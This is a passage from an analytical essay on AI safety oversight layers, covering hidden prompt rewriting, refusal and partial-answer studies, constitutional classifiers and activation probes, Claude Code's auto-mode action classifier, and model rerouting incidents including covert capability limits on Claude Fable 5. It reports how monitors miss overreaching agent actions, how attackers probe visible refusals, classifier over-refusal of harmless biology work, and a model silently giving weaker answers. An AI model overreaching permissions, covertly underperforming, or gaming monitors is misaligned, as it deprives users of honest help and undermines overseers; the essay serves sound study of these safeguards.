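But part of the improvement came from the model that wrote the answer. When a small Llama model both rewrote the requests and answered them, the new answers won only 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent when GPT-4o answered the small model's rewrites. The main results don't include GPT-4o's answers to the users' original words, which would have shown how much the rewriting itself added. The researchers also chose conversations in which the first answer had disappointed the user, so a second attempt had a good chance of doing better even without rewriting.

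Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 100 rewrites, and at least two of them read each one. They judged that 74 percent strongly preserved the user's intent, 21 percent preserved it somewhat and 5 percent did worse. They also found possible assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations. They rated these "very" plausible in 65 percent of the 74, which leaves about 26 conversations where the rewrite relied on assumptions they rated less plausible. The users never saw the rewrites, so nobody knows how many of the plausible assumptions were true.

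One losing rewrite assumed that the user had Excel 2016. The guess was reasonable, but one short question would have made it unnecessary. Sarkar and colleagues found no clear relationship between how plausible an assumption was and whether the new answer was better. They recommend that a model ask a follow-up question early in a conversation instead of guessing.

The rewrites that failed to preserve intent are the most relevant to safety. Most were of requests for explicit or inappropriate writing, which triggered the rewriter's own content rules. The rewriter had instructions to keep the user's goal, but it made these requests more appropriate and often changed their intent completely. In one case it assumed that the user wanted a story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate". The 74 percent average is therefore a poor guide to how well safety rewriting preserves intent,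 because it includes rewrites that only tidied up a prompt's structure, and these were much more likely to keep its meaning.

### When people judge answers to their own prompts

In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models*, Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked the people who wrote the prompts to judge the results. Participants continued ten conversations, and either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 sorted each of their prompts into one of 24 types of intent. Participants said whether the model had chosen correctly. They then saw two answers in random order, one to their own prompt and one to a version reworded with a template for that intent, and picked the one they preferred.

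The analysis covered only cases in which the model had recognized the intent correctly and the two answers were similar in length. Even so, participants preferred the answer to their original prompt 56.6 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 and 53.5 percent with GPT-4, though the GPT-4 result was not significantly different from an even split. Evidently, a model can know roughly what kind of help someone wants and still fail to improve their request.

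The templates were crude compared with Sarkar and colleagues' rewrites. One was a request for "a step-by-step tutorial or instruction", whatever the topic. Both models are also old. The study is therefore compatible with the finding that a good rewriter can help, but it suggests caution about results that rely on another model's preferences.

Participants were still interested in rewording as a tool to use themselves. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues asked whether they would try the templates, the average answers were 4.0 and 3.8 on a five-point scale, or "likely". Someone who picks a template can see what it adds and delete it if the answer gets worse.

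*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a more developed version of this idea, an image tool that asks the user questions and shows its interpretation of the request as an editable list of requirements. Users reported that they were better able to give the tool the right input, and they could correct one feature without starting again. Users can see how their words relate to the results, which hidden rewriting prevents, although this approach depends on them noticing when something on the list is wrong.

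### Refusals and partial answers

The alternative to rewriting is often refusal, which people strongly dislike. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from StepGuard's) measured this with 480 participants in the United States. Each participant sent eight prepared requests to chatbots and rated the responses on seven-point scales. The researchers gave participants a motive for each request; half the motives were harmless and half were malicious. For example, someone asking "How do vaccines work?" might be a medical student or might be writing a speech that falsely called vaccines harmful.

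GPT-4o had written five kinds of response in advance. The table shows estimated average ratings, calculated from the published regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
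| Refusal with no reason | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Participants clearly preferred partial answers to the other three restricted responses. Giving a reason also helped, but much less. The user's motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which poses a difficulty for safety because people playing malicious users also preferred to get what they had asked for.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial answers are the best way to decline a request. However, their partial answers were deliberately vague and contained no statement that anything was missing, which the paper describes as "an illusion of compliance". Participants mostly believed it. When they rated how far the chatbot had done what they asked, partial answers scored only 1.34 points below full answers, while refusals with no reason scored 4.18 points below.

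Participants also rated how transparent the chatbot seemed about its decisions on what to disclose. They rated partial answers, which concealed those decisions entirely, about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. People cannot report a lack of transparency if they don't know that something is missing, so a survey of users would be a poor way to find out whether hidden rewriting is acceptable.

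The study didn't test partial answers with a notice that some details had been left out. Such a notice might barely reduce satisfaction, or it might make the response feel like a refusal. The participants were also acting out someone else's motives, and a person who really needed the missing information would probably have noticed its absence sooner.

Companies have reasons to adopt partial help whether or not users consider it honest. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that training models to give safe partial help made their safe answers more helpful than training them to refuse, while safety stayed the same or improved in most categories. But its grading scale gave a flat refusal the lowest score for helpfulness, so any partial answer that was of some use would score higher. The scale also didn't measure whether users knew what they had been denied.

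### Explanations help less when refusals are frequent

An explanation can soften a refusal, but the effect may not last. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct and some wrong. The system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups were told only that the system was unable to answer, while others were also given a short reason, such as that it had found conflicting information.

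With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant change. Explanations are therefore not a reliable way to keep users happy when an oversight layer frequently stops harmless work. The reasons were only a few words long and concerned missing knowledge, not safety, so a more useful explanation might do better.

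Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. This makes satisfaction an unreliable way to judge rewriting. If a rewriting layer replaced a difficult request with an easier one and answered that confidently, users might well rate it above a system that declined a request it couldn't answer.

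Participants also judged the other answers of the system that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. Nahar and colleagues had thought occasional refusals might make a system seem more careful, but found no sign of this.

### Liking a result and agreeing to the change

Someone can like a response without having agreed to how it was produced. The shop owner might be delighted with the email that wrongly reported a deletion. To agree to the change, the owner would have to know about it and have a chance to say no.

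*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 users about system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model and usually keep from its users. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted transparency about these instructions and some meaningful control over them, although the kind of control they wanted depended on the behavior. The survey only asked for opinions, so it doesn't show whether people would read a notice that their request had been rewritten, or change anything because of it.

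None of these studies compared disclosed with undisclosed safety rewriting and had the affected users judge the results. A good experiment would let people bring tasks they care about and randomly assign each person to one of four groups. When the safety layer flagged a request, the first group would get a refusal with a reason, the second would get the result of a silent rewrite, and the third would get the same result with a notice showing the original and the changed words. The fourth would see the proposed change first and could accept it, edit it or cancel. The same design could test rerouting, such as ChatGPT's safety router.

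The flagged requests would need to include many harmless ones, because the users who make them have the most to lose from an unnecessary change. Participants would rate whether the result did what they wanted, and researchers could check whether participants had noticed any difference. To measure learning, they could later run each person's unaltered prompts on the same model, as Jahani and colleagues did with two of their groups.

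Participants in the silent-rewriting group would learn about the rewriting only at the end, when researchers could show them the change and ask whether they would have accepted it. The share who had liked their result but would have refused the change would directly measure how far satisfaction overstates consent.

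## How often blocking classifiers stop harmless work

An oversight layer has to detect a risk before it can block or rewrite a request or plan, and some of what it flags is harmless. Blocking systems provide the best evidence of how often this happens, because companies have published their error rates from real use. One Anthropic classifier flagged about one in 2,000 requests to its model. Another, on the newer Claude Fable 5, at first blocked almost every question about biology.

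### From written rules to a classifier

A constitutional classifier is a guard model trained on examples that another model generates from written rules. The rules, called a constitution, list forbidden and permitted subjects. A constitution about chemical weapons, for example, forbids obtaining restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the system, which Anthropic built to keep people from extracting weapons information from its Claude models. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers translated, reworded and disguised these examples to produce more of them, added ordinary harmless text, and trained two classifiers on the result. One checked the user's request, while the other scored Claude's answer as it appeared and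 cut it off once the score passed a threshold.

Without examples from the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks, probably because they were worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

An early prototype of a blocking classifier refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. It also increased the computation required by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95 percent of attacks.

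These results come from different systems. The testers attacked the prototype, and the later version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which covered more types of weapons, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74 percent. The choice of rules can therefore matter as much as the quality of the classifier.

### A cheap check on everything and a second check on a few

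The first version judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss an exchange that looked harmful only when both were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the request. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the new classifier used 50 percent more compute. The researchers made up for this by putting a check that uses much less compute in front of it.

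This check is a probe on the model's internal activity. As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe turns them into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer of the model at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one illustration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

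Training reduces false alarms in two ways. It averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger the probe. It also gives the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, which heavily penalizes confident false alarms. The probe can still rate a harmless opening as harmless, even if the exchange later becomes dangerous.

In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, a high probe score does not stop the answer. It sends the whole exchange to a stronger classifier, and the system then combines their raw scores:

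$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system classifies real requests without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal. A service that blocked everything the probe flagged would refuse about 110 times as many requests.

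Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the system would take roughly 1 percent more compute. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system, and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from different rules, models and periods. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073 percent of requests, so the like-for-like drop was about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.036 and 0.038 percent. The final system's clearest advantages are its low compute use and its resistance to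 attack.

The 0.05 percent also includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly refused at most one request in 2,000. The figure doesn't show how many of the refused requests were harmless.

### Who the average leaves out

Classifiers can have a low average error rate but a high one for people who work near a forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version of their classifiers on two sets of harmless chemistry exam questions. It wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the easier set and 26.05 percent of the harder one. Of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6 percent by itself, and the classifiers stopped another 3.4 percent. The classifiers' 3.4 percent is about nine times the 0.38-point average for all traffic.

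Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem seems to be that a small model can't interpret advanced chemistry. The newer probes may have a similar weakness, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

Claude Fable 5 is the most extreme example. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this form of rerouting a fallback. The classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they flagged most requests about biology and chemistry.

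These figures are compatible because most people don't ask about biology. If, say, 4 percent of sessions concerned biology and the classifier stopped 95 percent of them, the overall fallback rate would be 3.8 percent. A typical user might never see a fallback, even though a biologist would find the model nearly unusable.

Outside tests found the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8 percent of tasks in the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The pseudonymous tester seconds0 tried 120 harmless exam questions, and the classifier stopped 43. It stopped all 15 on high-school biology and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small, but the difference between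 subjects is too large to be chance.

Most of these stops resulted from a broad rule that Anthropic had chosen deliberately. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company included a safety margin of content that was very likely harmless, because misuse could be catastrophic and a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build.

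In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the rule by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for feedback and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests, so by its revised standard, the great majority of the requests the classifier had been stopping were acceptable.

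The 85 percent figure is another average, and people whose work depends most on biology probably gained the least. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork should see far fewer fallbacks, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The cybersecurity safeguards also still have a wide safety margin. In its documentation for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but says the safeguards will still block some harmless uses.

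A user may not have written the text that triggers a fallback. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers also read files, search results and saved memory. Someone who asked Fable 5 to organize a folder could be switched to Opus because of one toxicology report inside it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, after which the same text may cause another fallback.

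### False alarms in a coding agent

When a classifier checks an agent's actions, a single task can give it hundreds of chances to block something harmless. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most user approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, skip the classifier.

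The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It doesn't see tool results either, so instructions planted in them can't reach it.

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

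| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false positives but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17 percent miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

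In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. The shop owner's request to "clear out the old customer records" is similarly ambiguous.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The agent therefore has a limited number of chances to revise its action, similar to the loops in which guard models send back plans.

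The limit and the retry matter because even a low error rate can make a false block likely over a long task. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about 10 percent in 25 actions and 55 percent in 200. If every false block ended the session, many long tasks would fail. According to Anthropic, a false block usually adds only one retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a denial, but that figure also counts correct denials.

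Error rates can be much higher on unclear tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode blocked 19.8 percent of harmless actions and missed 81 percent of actions that went beyond the user's permission. The test covered only 253 actions, and another Claude model did the initial labelling, with human checks. But vague requests are common, and results from everyday coding at Anthropic may not apply to them.

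Asking the user every time doesn't appear to catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among their normal approval prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment also didn't compare how often people and the classifier reject harmless commands.

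### The same mistakes with a different response

In a hypothetical example, a service receives one million requests, ten of them harmful. Its classifier flags all ten, along with 490 harmless requests. The false positive rate is only 0.049 percent (490 of 999,990 harmless requests), but 98 percent of the flags (490 of 500) are wrong.

This happens because harmful requests are rare. Let $h$ be the share of all requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

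$$\frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)f}$$

In the example, $h$ is ten in a million and $r$ is 1. For half the flags to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to 0.001 percent, about 1/49 of its current value.

The response to a flag determines what happens to the 490 people with harmless requests:

| Response | What they receive | Who can easily notice the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A refusal | The user |
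| Rerouting with a notice | An answer from another model | The user |
| Return for revision | Work based on a new plan | The agent, and the user if the agent reports it |
| Silent rewriting | An answer to a changed request | Probably nobody |

Blocking wrongly refuses 490 people, while silent rewriting gives them a changed answer without telling them. Many of them may be better off with rewriting, since a changed answer can still contain most of what they needed. But the detector still flags the same 490 harmless requests by mistake.

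Rewriting does change who notices the mistakes. If one in ten of the blocked users complained, the developer would have 49 examples for improving the classifier. Anthropic asks Fable 5 users for such reports because, according to its help page, they help the company narrow its safeguards. Visible fallbacks also let outside testers count how often Fable 5 stopped biology questions. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the model's other safeguards gave no notice, and that Anthropic expected them to affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic. A developer can still look for silent mistakes by reviewing a sample of flagged requests, but it has to decide to do so and may not know what each user wanted.

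Silence may improve security, because a refusal tells attackers that the system has detected them, so they can keep trying new wordings until one works. Anthropic charges for some blocked Fable 5 requests to discourage coordinated attacks, so it seems to take this probing seriously. In the example, though, keeping ten harmful users unaware that they were detected would also mean misleading 490 harmless ones.

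A gentler response may also tempt designers to flag more requests. Constitutional Classifiers++ can use a probe that flags 5.5 percent of traffic because a second check follows. Fable 5's broad safeguards were easier to justify because, as Anthropic argued at launch, an answer from Opus is far better than an outright refusal. If a silent rewriting layer acted on everything that such a probe flagged, it would change about 55,000 of the million requests instead of 500. Those 55,000 changes might still draw fewer complaints than 500 refusals.

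### Training the model to give partial help

OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches the model itself to give as much help as the safety rules allow, without a separate decision about whether to stop a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a refusal with a reason and safer alternatives.

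The method grew out of a weakness in refusal training. OpenAI asked its o3 model for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material in two different wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other, because only the second sounded malicious. Safe-completion training puts the emphasis on what the answer contains. During reinforcement learning, each answer $i$ earns a reward

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

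where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. To use invented scores, a detailed but dangerous answer might get $1 \times 0 = 0$, a bare refusal $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and a useful general answer $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The model would learn to give the general answer.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts that could have either a good or a bad purpose. Its safe answers were also slightly more helpful on those prompts and on harmless ones. Their helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The version trained the old way usually refused those prompts outright.

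Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, gave similar verdicts on prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 percent. The rest were ties.

The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may account for only part of the gap.

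A model can give partial help and be open about what it leaves out. In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5's reply lists the details it won't provide, then points to safety standards and offers a general template. The reward encourages transparent refusals, but it has no separate term for telling users what a partial answer omits. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative method that keeps the model's existing boundary for refusals and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to each refusal, so users can still see that the model has refused.

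Safe-completion training also depends on a detector, another model that scores the safety of each answer during training. If it wrongly scored a harmless, detailed answer at 0.5, that answer's reward would be at most 0.5, below the general answer's 0.6. The trained model could then give vague answers to every harmless question of that kind. A blocking classifier leaves a list of flagged requests that someone can review, but the vague answers would look like ordinary replies in the company's records.

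## What happened when products changed requests or models

Companies have used hidden rewriting and rerouting in popular products. OpenAI has altered image requests and moved sensitive conversations to other models. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that deliberately gave weaker answers to some questions without telling the user, then dropped the policy within two days after researchers and developers objected.

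### Hidden changes to image requests

In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 2 would show a wider range of people when a prompt mentioned a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". The company gave few details of the method. Users asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its words, and some of the signs read "black" or "female", which suggested that the system was adding such words to the end of the prompt. DALL-E 3, released in 2023, rewrote prompts partly for the same purpose, and OpenAI described this rewriting openly.

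In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced racially mixed groups when people asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 or America's founding fathers. Google then paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Users posted what looked like rewritten prompts with ethnic and gender terms added. Raghavan's explanation did not confirm that Gemini rewrote prompts, so the errors may have come from rewriting, from the way Google trained the image model, or from both.

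Either way, Gemini added a detail that the user had good reason to leave out. Someone who asks for a picture of German soldiers in 1943 doesn't need to specify their ethnicity, because the date and country already imply it. Google was trying to represent people fairly, not to prevent dangerous requests, so the episode is only indirect evidence about safety rewriting.

### OpenAI's switches to another model

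ChatGPT's safety router changed which model answered a message without changing the message itself. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It would do this no matter which model the user had picked.

Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with many devoted users, noticed that some replies had a different tone. ChatGPT was switching models for individual messages without announcing it in the conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This is weak disclosure, because people have to suspect a switch before they think to ask.

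Many of the complaints came from subscribers who felt they had paid for one model and were getting another. OpenAI expected the replacement to handle distress more carefully, so it was not necessarily worse. The dispute was at least partly about who chooses the model, so a better replacement would not have settled it.

In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of its automatic routing when it stopped switching people on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. The change applied to routing in general, so it is poor evidence that complaints about the routing of sensitive messages caused it. It is also impossible to tell from the complaints whether the router helped people in distress, who may have had no reason to post about it.

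In February 2026, OpenAI used rerouting for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that classifiers would monitor the use of GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable cybersecurity model, for suspicious activity. OpenAI rerouted flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and promised to notify users when this happened.

A notice is especially useful in programming. If a coding agent suddenly gets worse, a developer who doesn't know about the switch may spend hours looking for a mistake in the instructions or the code. The classifiers were also likely to flag some harmless work. OpenAI gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a careful maintainer or someone planning an attack. It warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them, and offered an identity-based program for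 people who needed fewer restrictions.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It offered the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of approved organizations. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request on a subject such as biology or cybersecurity, the product switched to Claude Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice.

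Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models, the most advanced ones, differently. Examples in the system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with each major model, included pipelines for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which said that the safeguards would "limit effectiveness" for these requests, that users would not see the safeguards, and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

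The passage named three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector changes the model's internal activity while it is working.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of numbers that alter the model's behavior, without retraining the whole model.

In its usual form, steering adds a fixed list of numbers $v$ to the model's activations $h$:

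$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction of $v$ corresponds to a behavior, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the change pushes the model towards it. The change doesn't alter the user's words.

Of the three methods, only prompt modification rewrites the request. Anthropic presented the methods as examples, so it is unclear how many requests it rewrote, if any. All three would look the same to the user, who would get an ordinary-looking reply from Fable 5 that was worse than the model could have produced.

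Fable 5's hidden safeguards were meant to make the help less useful, unlike the rewriting in the experiments with agents and image prompts. VALOR changes a prompt so that the user still gets a picture, and ReplayRCA's supervisors replaced an action so that the agent could finish the job correctly. A developer who asked Fable 5 to repair a fault in a training pipeline would get a poorer attempt at that repair rather than a safe version of it, and might then spend time and computing power testing it. The case is therefore strong evidence about how people react to secrecy, but weak evidence about how they would react to a hidden rewrite meant to help them.

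Weakening a model while it runs can also have side effects. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and behavior that resembled distress. Anthropic monitored the problem during development and found that the launched version did not increase apparent distress. It did not publish a comparable test of how much worse the answers became.

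### How many people it affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. As with blocking classifiers, a small average can hide a high rate for a few users. If the affected organizations produce a share $s$ of all traffic, the average rate within them is

$$\frac{0.03\%}{s}$$

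If large AI developers sent 1 percent of traffic, about 3 percent of their requests would be weakened, and about 30 percent would be if they sent 0.1 percent. Anthropic did not publish their share of traffic, but they probably send more requests than most customers, so the true rate could be well below either figure.

Some of those affected might have had no connection with a competing laboratory. Ready (2026), in a post also called *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes a small travel app for which he trained his own systems to represent and rank search results. He points out that models like CLIP were frontier research five years earlier, and that he now adapts them for a startup. The card gave examples of frontier development but no clear boundary, so he couldn't tell whether his work counted.

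Ready also writes that Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect 0.03 percent of developers, but that estimate was for traffic, and one developer can send thousands of requests. His main concern doesn't depend on the number. When Fable 5 gave him a bad answer about an AI component, he would have no way to tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction was in effect.

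That uncertainty affected far more people than the safeguards did, because anyone who used Fable 5 for machine learning could now suspect that an ordinary mistake was deliberate. A visible switch affects only the people whose requests trigger it. Everyone else can still assume that a poor answer is the best the model could produce.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics mainly objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open AI models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is misaligned. He found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but thought Anthropic had the right to use them, and he asked why the company didn't use the same kind of filter for AI research.

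Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' concern that the secrecy would also keep academic researchers from benchmarking Fable 5. A low score on an AI research task could reflect the model's ability or the safeguard's effect, and testers would have no record of which answers to exclude.

A second group of objections concerned Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.

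Anthropic also gave safety as a reason. It said faster AI development could help other companies build systems as dangerous as its own without similar protections, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical safeguard because some users would ignore the terms. The safeguard could serve both safety and commercial advantage, and the public record doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gave to each.

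Other critics wanted the restriction removed entirely, so a notice would not answer their objections. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the restriction would hold back medical research that depends on AI. Willison also disliked the idea of slowing down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

The public record is good evidence of what these critics disliked, but not of what Fable 5's users in general thought. AI researchers and developers were the most likely to trigger the safeguards and to read a 319-page system card. Because the safeguards affected so little traffic, many of those who complained had probably never received a weakened answer and were objecting to the possibility. Others barely mentioned the issue. Goldman notes that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, wrote about the model's strong performance without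 focusing on the restrictions.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguards, and why it stopped

Anthropic reversed the policy late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI. It apologized and announced that flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for the hidden safeguards. Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time, and that hidden ones could target requests more narrowly, so it could launch quickly with very few false positives.

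The argument is that a visible switch, like a refusal, lets attackers keep rewording a request until it gets through. To resist this, the classifier must also flag requests near the forbidden subject, including many harmless ones. An attacker who sees no switch gets much less information, so a hidden classifier can work while flagging a narrower range of requests.

The argument is plausible, and Anthropic acted in line with it. When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic had first chosen fewer mistakes that nobody could see over more mistakes that users could notice and report, and it later called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

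But a skilled attacker can still learn something about a hidden safeguard. A rival AI company could give Fable 5 problems with known answers and compare its results with those of other models. Companies that build frontier models test them constantly, so the intended targets were probably better able to detect weakened answers than someone like Ready. They could also learn what to look for from the published policy.

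Outsiders could not check the claim of very few false positives either, because Anthropic did not publish an error rate for the hidden version.

Later evidence suggests that a visible safeguard can be reasonably precise if the company has time to improve it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* reports that by September 2026, frontier AI development was one of the three categories with the lowest measured false positive rates. The document gives no percentages, so this only shows how the safeguard compares with Anthropic's others. Still, the company had kept the notice and apparently avoided the high error rates of its cybersecurity classifier.

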